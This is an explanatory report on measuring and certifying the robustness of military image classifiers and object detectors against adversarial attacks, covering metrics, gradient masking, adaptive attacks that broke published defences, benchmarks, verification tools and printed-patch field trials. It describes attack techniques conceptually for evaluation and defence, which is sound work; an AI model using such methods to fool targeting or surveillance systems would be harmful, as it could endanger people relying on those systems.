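Only 520 images survived both attacks. Since robust accuracy counts only the images that survive every allowed change, it is at most 52%. Reporting only the stronger attack would give 60%, and averaging the two would give 62.5%. Both figures are too high, because an enemy can choose whichever attack works on the vehicle in question. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best against it, then averaging over the images.

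The two totals are not enough to calculate the 52%. If 650 images survive one attack and 600 survive the other, anywhere from 300 to 600 could survive both. A certifying body therefore needs the result for each image, including for each run when one attack is repeated from different random starting points. Repeating an attack this way can often lower the measured accuracy by 10% or more, according to Tramèr and colleagues.

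The attack success rate normally excludes images that the model got wrong before the attack. Attack A succeeds on 300 of the 950 remaining images, or about 32%, and attack B on 350, or about 37%. At least one of the attacks succeeds on 430, or about 45%. A supplier could reasonably count the 50 original errors too and report that the model fails under attack on 480 of all 1,000 images, or 48%. Because the same test can produce either figure, a requirement has to state the denominator.

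It should also state which kind of error counts as a failure. In the first version of the example, the classifier correctly labelled 495 military vehicles and 455 civilian ones. Suppose that 330 of the 430 successful attacks made a military vehicle look civilian and the other 100 did the reverse. The overall success rate is 45%, but an enemy trying to hide a convoy succeeds on 330 of the 495 military vehicles, or 67%, while an enemy trying to provoke a strike on civilians succeeds on 100 of the 455 civilian ones, or 22%.

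A robust accuracy figure applies to one budget, ε. If testers record the smallest successful change for every image, they can calculate robust accuracy at any ε as the share of images whose smallest known change is larger than ε. An image that the model already gets wrong is recorded as zero. As before, the weakness is that a better attack might find a smaller change.

Object detectors need a different measure because they draw boxes around several objects in an image. A box usually counts as correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. As the tester lowers the minimum confidence for a box to count, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision summarises the curve of precision against recall for one class of object, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all classes. The loss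 of mAP under attack is the mAP without the attack minus the mAP with it.

*CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, from the Pentagon-funded test bed Armory, reports results for an attack called Robust DPatch on simulated street scenes. Over 31 images, the attack lowered one detector's mAP from 0.76 to 0.68. The share of objects that the detector missed completely rose from 19% to 27%, and the number of objects it reported that weren't there rose from 3.97 to 4.48 per image. For a crew that has to find every vehicle, the rise in missed objects matters more than the 0.08 loss in mAP, which looks mild and doesn't show missed objects separately.

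### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can check. When an attack fails, either no damaging change exists within the budget or the search was too weak to find one. The 520 surviving images are a mixture of these two cases in unknown proportions. Attacks can therefore only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a lower bound requires a mathematical proof.

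A search can fail because the gradient is useless, even though the model can still be fooled. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can happen by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that multiplying all of a model's raw scores by a large constant leaves every label unchanged but can push the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the model looks robust. On one published model, they found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and that dividing the raw scores by a constant made the measurement much more accurate.

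Many published defences turned out to work this way. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models that the defences' designers had chosen.

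One of the seven defenses, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so the encoding's output changes in jumps and has no usable derivative. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. They reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when running the model forward but used a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

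Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classification. Its designers considered an attack that covered many random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over random draws of the resizing and padding, which reduced accuracy to zero.

The natural remedy was to demand adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with knowledge of the particular defence. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with such a test. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of them tested this way, and defeated them all. Many of the original evaluators had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

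Tramèr and colleagues' clearest case is k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. As a result, tiny changes to the input make the output jump. Its designers had tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues used 100 steps, and at each one they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image to smooth out the jumps.

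| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | After an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "cleans" images first | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

All four rows use a budget of about 8 levels out of 255. Detectors of adversarial images did no better. One, with a reported detection rate of 71.4%, flagged images whose scores shifted unusually under added noise, so Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial images whose scores resembled those of ordinary ones. The detection rate fell to zero, below the rate of false alarms on unmodified images.

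A certifying body can look for signs that a supplier's attack failed for the wrong reason. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- a single-step attack beats one that takes many steps
- an attack that sees only outputs beats one that sees the parameters
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack doesn't
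- a larger budget doesn't produce more successes

These checks take little effort, and they can expose a flawed test from its own published results. In the original results for thermometer encoding, a transfer attack lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. But passing the checks is weak evidence that a test is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some cases of gradient masking show none of them.

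The TAID Working Group's May 2025 risk guideline for European defence still lists gradient masking as a technique for defending models, alongside adversarial training and adding random noise to inputs. A supplier could follow that advice and score better on a weak test without making the model any harder for a competent enemy to fool. The guideline also names explainability and reliability as the metrics for evasion attacks, but not the group's separate robustness metric.

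AI models may come to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues concluded "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether AI models can break published defences on their own. It reports the average robust accuracy that remains after the attacks (85.8% if an attack does nothing) and the number of defences whose accuracy the AI cuts to less than half the original. If AI models become good at this, testers will be able to run a tailored attack on every model they receive, and so will their enemies. Testers would then need to repeat older tests, even on models that nobody has changed.

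### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Until then, most testers start with a standard set of attacks. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove the choices that let evaluators, deliberately or not, run a weak test. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and restarts from the best point so far
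- the same search with a different loss, which doesn't change when someone multiplies the model's scores by a constant
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and makes up to 5,000 queries per image

The last of these is a safeguard against gradient masking, because it doesn't use gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. A gap also appears in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), where accuracy for one training method was 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

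Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but a military tester may not be able to run it unmodified. The loss in its second attack uses the third- and fourth-highest class scores, so it needs at least four classes, and the invented classifier has only two. Its testers would have to substitute another loss, and they should say so in their report, because readers would otherwise assume that a score labelled "AutoAttack" came from the standard version.

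RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its main table covers CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as trucks and frogs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 8 brightness levels. Beside the AutoAttack score it shows the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any accepted evaluation has reached, including adaptive attacks. These are some of the entries:

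| Model | Accuracy with no attack | Under AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

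The last model led the table in 2026. MeanSparse would be ahead on AutoAttack alone, but an adaptive attack moved it into second place. A buyer who compared the two suppliers using only AutoAttack would have ranked them in the wrong order. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses the superseded figure, listing MeanSparse as the most robust model at 75.28%.

The best score on this benchmark has risen slowly, from 44% in 2018 to nearly 74% in 2024. Bunzel counted 98 robust models in the table, none of them newer than 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. Scores are lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leading entry has a best known robust accuracy of 42.66%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, Bunzel found an average of 46.69% across 30 robust models, where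 the attack had half the budget.

Making a model more robust also lowers its ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared the robust CIFAR-10 models with the same or similar networks trained in the usual way and found that the robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average when not under attack. On ImageNet the gap was 8.5 points. A force that rarely meets such attacks would be using a less accurate model most of the time, which is a reason to report both robustness and ordinary accuracy and let the certifying body weigh them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training becomes harder to apply as models grow and doesn't carry over from one threat model to another. It concludes that no existing defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

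A model without such training will probably score close to zero at these budgets. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly all such models below 10% accuracy, so it uses a gentler test to compare them. If every unhardened military model under test scores zero at 8 levels, testers learn more from a curve of accuracy against smaller budgets.

RobustBench excludes models that make random choices when classifying, models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, and models that run an optimisation loop for each image, because standard attacks tend to overestimate their robustness. These models need adaptive evaluations, which RobustBench's maintainers say take a lot of time and by definition can't be standardised. A place on the leaderboard is evidence about a training method but doesn't show how robust a model is on aerial images of vehicles, so the testers still have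 to attack the model that the unit will use.

### The Pentagon's test tools

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme because, according to its *GARD* page, existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and existing tests often used simple measures that might have little to do with security. GARD was meant to produce defences against broad categories of attack and to test them in realistic scenarios.

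GARD's most lasting product may be its testing tools. Armory is a software test bed in which researchers run a defence against known attacks in a set scenario and can then change the scenario and repeat the test. It draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library that the TAID Working Group also lists among its suggested tools. Armory's scenarios cover audio as well as images. In one, an adversary tries to evade a system that identifies speakers by voice or to impersonate someone else, and the measures include accuracy and the amount of computation the attack needs. GARD also released APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors.

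The programme found, as academic studies had, that researchers often believed a defence would work against a range of attacks, then discovered that it failed against even minor deviations (DARPA, 2021). Google Research therefore supplied "test dummies", defences with known flaws that evaluators can practise finding. This seems a sensible use of public money, because the failures of 2018 and 2020 were mostly failures of evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to defeat the thirteen defences they tested.

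GARD's scenarios also had simplifications. In its seventh evaluation, testers digitally inserted patches into images from a driving simulator. They did not limit how much a patch could differ from its surroundings, because it covered only a small part of the scene. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) changed this set-up by rendering the patches inside the simulator. Unlike digitally inserted patches, these look different to the camera depending on the weather and nearby objects.

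According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA planned to end GARD in fiscal year 2024, for which the Pentagon had requested $10 million, and passed some of GARD's tools to the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. A successor package, Armory Library, makes the methods available to general users.

The CDAO's own collection of test software, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), includes HEART, which adapts ART for defence testers. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* page recommends plotting a model's performance against the effort of the attack, such as the size of the change or the number of queries. The main measure is accuracy for classifiers and mAP for detectors, with separate measures for objects that vanish from a detector's output and objects that it invents. A curve is harder to manipulate than a single score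 because a supplier can't report only the level of attack effort at which the model looks good.

Another JATIC tool, NRTK, tests natural robustness by simulating changes such as lower resolution and sensor noise. In NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations*, testers apply a range of these changes to an image and compute the detector's mAP at each level. They run the test through MAITE, a common interface that lets JATIC's tools work with the same models and datasets. Because mAP can be used for both natural and adversarial tests, testers can compare how much sensor noise and attacks each lower a detector's score.

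JATIC can't supply an expert who studies a particular model and invents an attack for it. A tester who runs HEART's stock attacks gets an upper bound on robust accuracy, and for an unusual design that bound may be far too high. DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to address this gap by building an AI red team that can serve as an example for others, along with the tools and methods it needs. The team's specialists would attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions. Because they would attack the whole system, including its sensors, software and operators, their results should be a better guide to how it will perform on a mission than robust accuracy on a set of images. The results will be harder to compare between systems unless the team records how much access, time and skill each successful attack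 took.

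## Proving that no small change can alter the output

Of the invented classifier's 1,000 images, 520 survived both attacks, and the attacks can't show how many of those a better attack would break. A mathematical proof can settle the matter for some of them. Machine-learning researchers call such a proof a certificate, and they call a model "certified" if it comes with many of them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that the word promises more security than the method delivers. (Montague works at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group.)

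In defence, certification is an authorised body's decision about a system in a stated use. A researcher's certificate is a mathematical result about one model, one input and one set of changes. "Proof" is a safer name for this result, because a supplier could truthfully advertise a "certified robust" model that no authority has examined.

### Bounding what a network can output

A verifier is software that calculates what a network could output for a whole range of inputs at once. Take a toy network that sees two pixels, with brightness *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 2. It has two neurons. One adds the pixels and the other subtracts *x*₂ from *x*₁. Each passes its result on if it is positive and otherwise passes on zero, a rule called ReLU. The network's score is

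*s* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 1.8,

and a score above zero means "military". The original image scores 5 − 1 − 1.8 = 2.2. With a budget of ε = 1, the attacker can move *x*₁ anywhere from 2 to 4 and *x*₂ anywhere from 1 to 3.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries these ranges through the network. The adding neuron's output must be between 3 and 7, and the subtracting neuron's between 0 and 3, so the score can't be lower than 3 − 3 − 1.8 = −1.8. Because this bound is below zero, it proves nothing. It doesn't reveal an attack either, because a score of −1.8 would need *x*₁ to be 2 in one neuron and 4 in the other.

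Better methods keep track of the fact that both neurons see the same pixels. They replace the bent ReLU function with a straight line that lies on or above it. For differences between −1 and 3, ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) is never more than 0.75 × (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1). Substituting this line gives

*s* ≥ 0.25*x*₁ + 1.75*x*₂ − 2.55,

which is never below −0.3. That is much closer, but still not a proof.

Branch and bound completes the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the subtracting neuron outputs *x*₁ − *x*₂, so the score is 2*x*₂ − 1.8, which is at least 0.2. If *x*₁ is smaller, that neuron outputs zero, so the score is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.8, which is at least 1.2. The score stays above zero in both cases, so no change within the budget can alter the label.

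Real networks can have thousands of neurons that could be either active or inactive. Each split can double the number of cases, and 30 such neurons allow more than a billion combinations. A verifier drops a case as soon as its bound rises above zero, which saves a lot of work on easy images and much less on hard ones. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues describe verification as NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every problem. Verifiers therefore run with a time limit and end with a proof, a counterexample or no verdict.

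*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves everything that is true. Interval bounds are sound but far from complete, as the toy network shows.

### Verified accuracy and the gap above it

Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the right output survives every change within the budget. Research papers usually call it certified accuracy. Suppose that testers run a verifier on the invented classifier, with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels as in the attack tests, and it proves 310 images safe:

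| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong label with no attack | 50 |
| An attack changed the label | 430 |
| No attack worked, and no proof either | 210 |
| Proved safe | 310 |

The proofs show that the true robust accuracy is at least 31%, and the attacks show that it is at most 52%. The results don't justify taking the midpoint, since the 210 undecided images could all be safe or all be breakable. If the pass mark were 40%, these measurements alone couldn't show whether the classifier meets it. More computing time or a better attack would settle some of the 210.

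A supplier can make a model look more robust than it is by testing it with a weak attack. A weak but sound verifier makes the model look less robust than it is, so the supplier has good reason to use the best sound verifier available. An unsound verifier can report false proofs and so make the model look more robust than it is.

Each of the 310 proofs covers only one photograph, so none applies to the next one the drone takes. As a forecast for new images, the 31% is a sample estimate like any other test score, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way from chance alone.

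### Proof by adding noise

Bound propagation needs access to every layer of the network, and it becomes slow on large ones. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by building a new classifier around the old one. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to an image many times over and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove how far an attacker can move an image without changing that majority label. Their procedure for one image is as follows:

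1. Choose a noise level σ. To make a noisy copy, add to each pixel a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify a small batch of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common label as the candidate.
3. Classify a larger, fresh batch and count how many copies get the candidate label.
4. From that count, calculate *p*, a lower confidence bound on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label.
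5. If *p* is above one half, report the label and a radius *R*. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 1.96 for 0.975.

The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. When an attacker changes the image by δ, the cloud shifts by δ. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the majority label must keep most of its share. Cohen and his co-authors worked out the least favourable classifier consistent with *p*. Even for that classifier, the share of copies with the majority label can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). The proof makes no assumptions about how the original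 classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size or design.

Suppose that σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that all 1,000 noisy copies of an image get the label "military". The tester accepts a 0.001 chance of error. The lower bound is then

*p* = 0.001^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.993,

and the radius is *R* = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.993) ≈ 1.23. If ten of the copies had been labelled "civilian", the radius would have been about 0.99. More copies help, but slowly: 100,000 copies in full agreement give a radius of only about 1.91.

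The radius is an ℓ2 distance, and a radius of 1.23 is about 314 brightness levels on the scale from 0 to 255. In a grey image of 10,000 pixels, the proof covers an attacker who brightens every pixel by 2 levels (an ℓ2 distance of 200) but not one who brightens every pixel by 8 (a distance of 800). A result from smoothing can't simply replace the 310 proofs in the earlier table, because those use a different norm and cover a different set of changes.

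The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a unit that fields the original classifier because it is faster gets no protection. The smoothed classifier is slower because it has to classify many noisy copies of every image. In the 2019 experiments, a prediction from 100 copies of a full-sized photograph took 0.15 seconds, while calculating a radius from 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. Newer hardware is faster, but calculating a radius from 100,000 copies still takes 100,000 times as many classifications as running the original classifier once.

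The guarantee also holds only with the stated confidence. With an error rate of 0.001 per image, a test on 1,000 images could produce one false radius on average. The calculation assumes the tester runs the procedure once for each image. If a supplier repeated it and kept the largest radius, the results would look better but the stated confidence would no longer apply.

An attacker trying to hide a vehicle can also stay just inside the radius and bring the vote close to a tie. The fielded version, which uses fewer copies, will then often abstain, a weakness that Cohen and colleagues themselves point out. Whether an abstention counts as a success for the enemy depends on what happens to the image next, and it probably doesn't if an analyst looks at it.

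More noise allows larger radii but obscures the image. On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. Developers also have to train the original classifier on noisy images, because ordinary training doesn't include them. Researchers have since tried to avoid training from scratch. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024), for example, adapts an existing model by adjusting a small part of it.

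### How large a network is within reach

The best public evidence on verifiers that give absolute proofs comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track, and the competition grew to 13 tools and 24 sets in 2026.

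α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won in 2026, as it had every year since 2021. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Some of its results were:

| Task | Parameters in the network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
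|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying small photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, classifying full-sized photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

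These figures aren't verified accuracies, because the teams that propose the problems often leave out those that are too easy. They do show that a network's size is a poor guide to whether anyone can verify it. The verifier settled every problem for VGG-16, the largest network, though some of those problems let the attacker change only one pixel. More than a third of the problems for the transformers, which are about two thousand times smaller, were still undecided after 100 seconds each. In those problems the attacker could change every pixel, but only by one brightness level out of 255. Transformers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, which would be a striking advance if the proofs are correct. But the problem set contains almost no images with known counterexamples,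 so it might not expose a verifier that reports false proofs.

The maintenance result may be the most encouraging for military uses. Collins Aerospace supplied those networks as a realistic avionics case, and several tools settled all 62 problems. The networks take sensor readings rather than photographs, so an engineer can state and check a property such as "more wear never gives a longer predicted life". Verification is less advanced for object detectors. In 66 of 72 problems using images of 52 by 52 pixels, α,β-CROWN proved that at least one box from a simplified detector would still identify the object.

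The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. It scored 2,278.6 points against the winner's 2,344.0 and had no wrong answers in the main track. If researchers can build a competitive verifier that quickly with AI, a certifying body could use a second one, built separately from the supplier's, and compare the results.

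That comparison is useful because eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The winner gave one, in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but users usually have to trust the verifier when it reports a proof. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of having tools produce proofs that other software can check.

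Another change in 2026 was VNN-LIB 2.0, a richer language for stating properties, which can describe two networks at once. A tester could use it to ask whether a model compressed for a drone's onboard computer always agrees with the original within a set tolerance. So far, researchers have tried such comparisons only on small networks.

### What provable robustness costs

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network partly on its own bounds, so that the bounds stay tight. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six networks this way and tried to prove every image in their test sets, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The results for the three wider networks were:

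| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy with no attack | Verified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the true robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network lies between 34.60% and about 36%. That interval is far narrower than the invented classifier's 31% to 52%, but the accuracy is still low. At the same budget, RobustBench's leading model scores 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on unattacked images, though nobody has verified it. The unverified model is probably the more robust of the two, and it is certainly far more accurate on unattacked images. Requiring a high verified accuracy could therefore lead a programme to choose a worse model.

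Verification can also be slow. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts ran out of time. If each of the invented classifier's 210 undecided images took the full 1,000 seconds, the testers would use about 58 hours of computing without deciding any of them. A proof also applies only to the exact parameters that the verifier examined, so the testers would have to repeat the verification after every retraining. That may be practical for a model that changes monthly, but it probably isn't for one that a unit updates overnight.

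### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The international standard on this subject is ISO/IEC 24029, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Its first part gives an overview of techniques for assessing robustness, and its second part (2023) sets out how to use formal methods.

The most useful contract requirement concerns a model's stability when its input changes. A stability criterion must define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property expected to hold. For the invented classifier, the inputs could be every image within 8 brightness levels of a given photograph, the outputs could be the two labels, and the property could be that the label stays "military". Testers who compare two models must use the same task, range of inputs and objective for both. A supplier who reports 60% verified accuracy at 2/255 therefore can't claim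 to beat a rival with 35% at 8/255.

The standard also distinguishes local properties, which concern the surroundings of one sample, from global properties, which hold for all possible inputs. Global properties are practical when each input has a meaning. In the collision-avoidance networks, the five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so an engineer can state a rule for every approach from a certain direction. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to check such rules in the company's engineering software, which has included an interface to the verifier since a 2026 release. Nobody can write a similar rule for "every image of a military vehicle", so engineers prove local properties for image classifiers and report a percentage.

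### Changes that the proofs leave out

Cullen and colleagues point out that the usual distance measures are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. If a camera moves slightly, the image can shift by one pixel, which changes some pixels along a sharp edge between a dark truck and pale sand by 100 brightness levels or more. A viewer would hardly notice, but the shifted image lies far outside an ℓ∞ budget of 8. That budget covers changes of up to 8 levels in each pixel, which is not how an enemy on the ground alters what the camera sees.

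Researchers can also write other kinds of change into the property. ISO/IEC gives the example of proving that an image keeps its label under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. In practice, the changes covered are still tiny. In a set of 2026 competition problems about an indoor robot's camera, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100, but the camera movements were only roughly 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, much less than a drone's camera moves in a light wind. The verifier also settled all 72 problems in another set, which uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. Those proofs are only as good as the second network's accuracy in generating slanted digits.

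A proof also doesn't show that the label is right. A classifier that called every vehicle "military" would be provably robust at every radius. Verified accuracy excludes wrong labels during testing, but in the field nobody knows the correct label in advance. If an enemy has already altered an image enough to make a tank look civilian, the verifier may well prove that the label "civilian" is stable. Operators who see a "certified" mark beside that label could trust it more than they should. Cullen and colleagues add that the radius can help an attacker by showing where to search, so only people with trusted access should see it.

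*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends these proofs as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses and as a way out of the cycle in which new attacks defeat existing defences. The second argument is convincing because a sound proof at 2/255 will still hold after someone invents a better attack. The first depends on the threat. Resistance to small changes is a sensible minimum if an enemy can get into the data link and alter pixels directly. But if the enemy can only paint and cover vehicles, a model with poor verified accuracy might still do better in the field than one with a high score, and testers would learn more by testing the model on painted vehicles.

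### Rounding in the fielded hardware

The proofs described so far apply to a network that calculates with exact numbers, but computers round. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. In double precision, the answer is 1. The order of the steps can also change the result, and graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can differ between machines and even between runs.

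*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors made two verifiers unsound. Developers have since built verifiers that account for rounding in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because the fielded network also rounds, and may do so differently from the verifier. They built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested missed the difference.

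Differences between the verified system and the fielded one matter more if they are deliberate. Accidental differences are usually very small, so testers can compare the network's scores on the two systems and check that the proved margin is larger than any difference they find. The toy network's margin of 0.2 would be ample if the scores differed by 0.0001. This comparison gives little protection against a supplier who has deliberately hidden a change in behaviour, since the change may appear only under conditions that the testers didn't reproduce.

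One remedy is to verify the program that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of code, from single neurons to whole networks, with known answers for testing tools that attempt this. Another remedy is to use fixed-point arithmetic, which lets engineers put a firm limit on the rounding error. The 2026 competition handled a similar problem by specifying the software versions in which a counterexample had to work. A contract can likewise specify the processor, software version and number format alongside the norm and ε.

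## Robustness to physical attacks, failing sensors and unfamiliar conditions

An enemy on the ground can attack a model without altering pixels, by painting a vehicle, covering it with a net, parking a decoy beside it or jamming the sensor. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns that an adversary can still use camouflage, concealment and deception against an Air Force system with strong cyber defences.

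A pixel budget, which limits how much an attacker may change an image, describes physical attacks poorly. Suppose a painted panel on a truck's roof covers 200 of an image's 10,000 pixels and changes each by 150 brightness levels. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 allows each pixel to change by at most 8 levels, so attack scores and proofs at that budget don't cover the panel. The panel's change is also larger in ℓ2 norm, at 150 × √200, or about 2,120, compared with 800 for brightening every pixel by 8 levels. Yet the budget gives the attacker too much control, because it allows exact changes to all 10,000 pixels, while a painter controls only the panel, and only roughly.

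The panel also has to work from wherever the drone is. If the drone doubles its height, the panel covers about 50 pixels instead of 200, and its fine detail blurs. The viewing angle, light and dust also change how the panel appears in the image. A threat model for a physical attack therefore has to state what the enemy can place and where, and at what distances and angles, and in what weather, the attack must work.

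### Printed patterns on vehicles

Field trials of printed patterns have had very mixed results. In a study led by the RAND Corporation, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first pasted patterns digitally into overhead images. The smaller patterns cut one detector's mAP from 0.71 to 0.14 and another's from 0.45 to 0.19. The researchers then printed patterns, placed them on a Jeep's roof or on the ground along its route in the Californian desert, and filmed the Jeep from a drone. In 22 videos, mostly shot from 400 feet, they found no frame in which a pattern worked.

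The printed patterns did cause false detections in close-up phone photographs, so printing alone doesn't explain the failure. The researchers suspect the problem was scale. In one of their sets of satellite images, each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so a pattern 160 pixels wide would measure 48 metres on the ground, while the largest printed sheets were about 1.2 metres wide. In one digital example, shrinking the pattern by about a tenth cancelled its effect.

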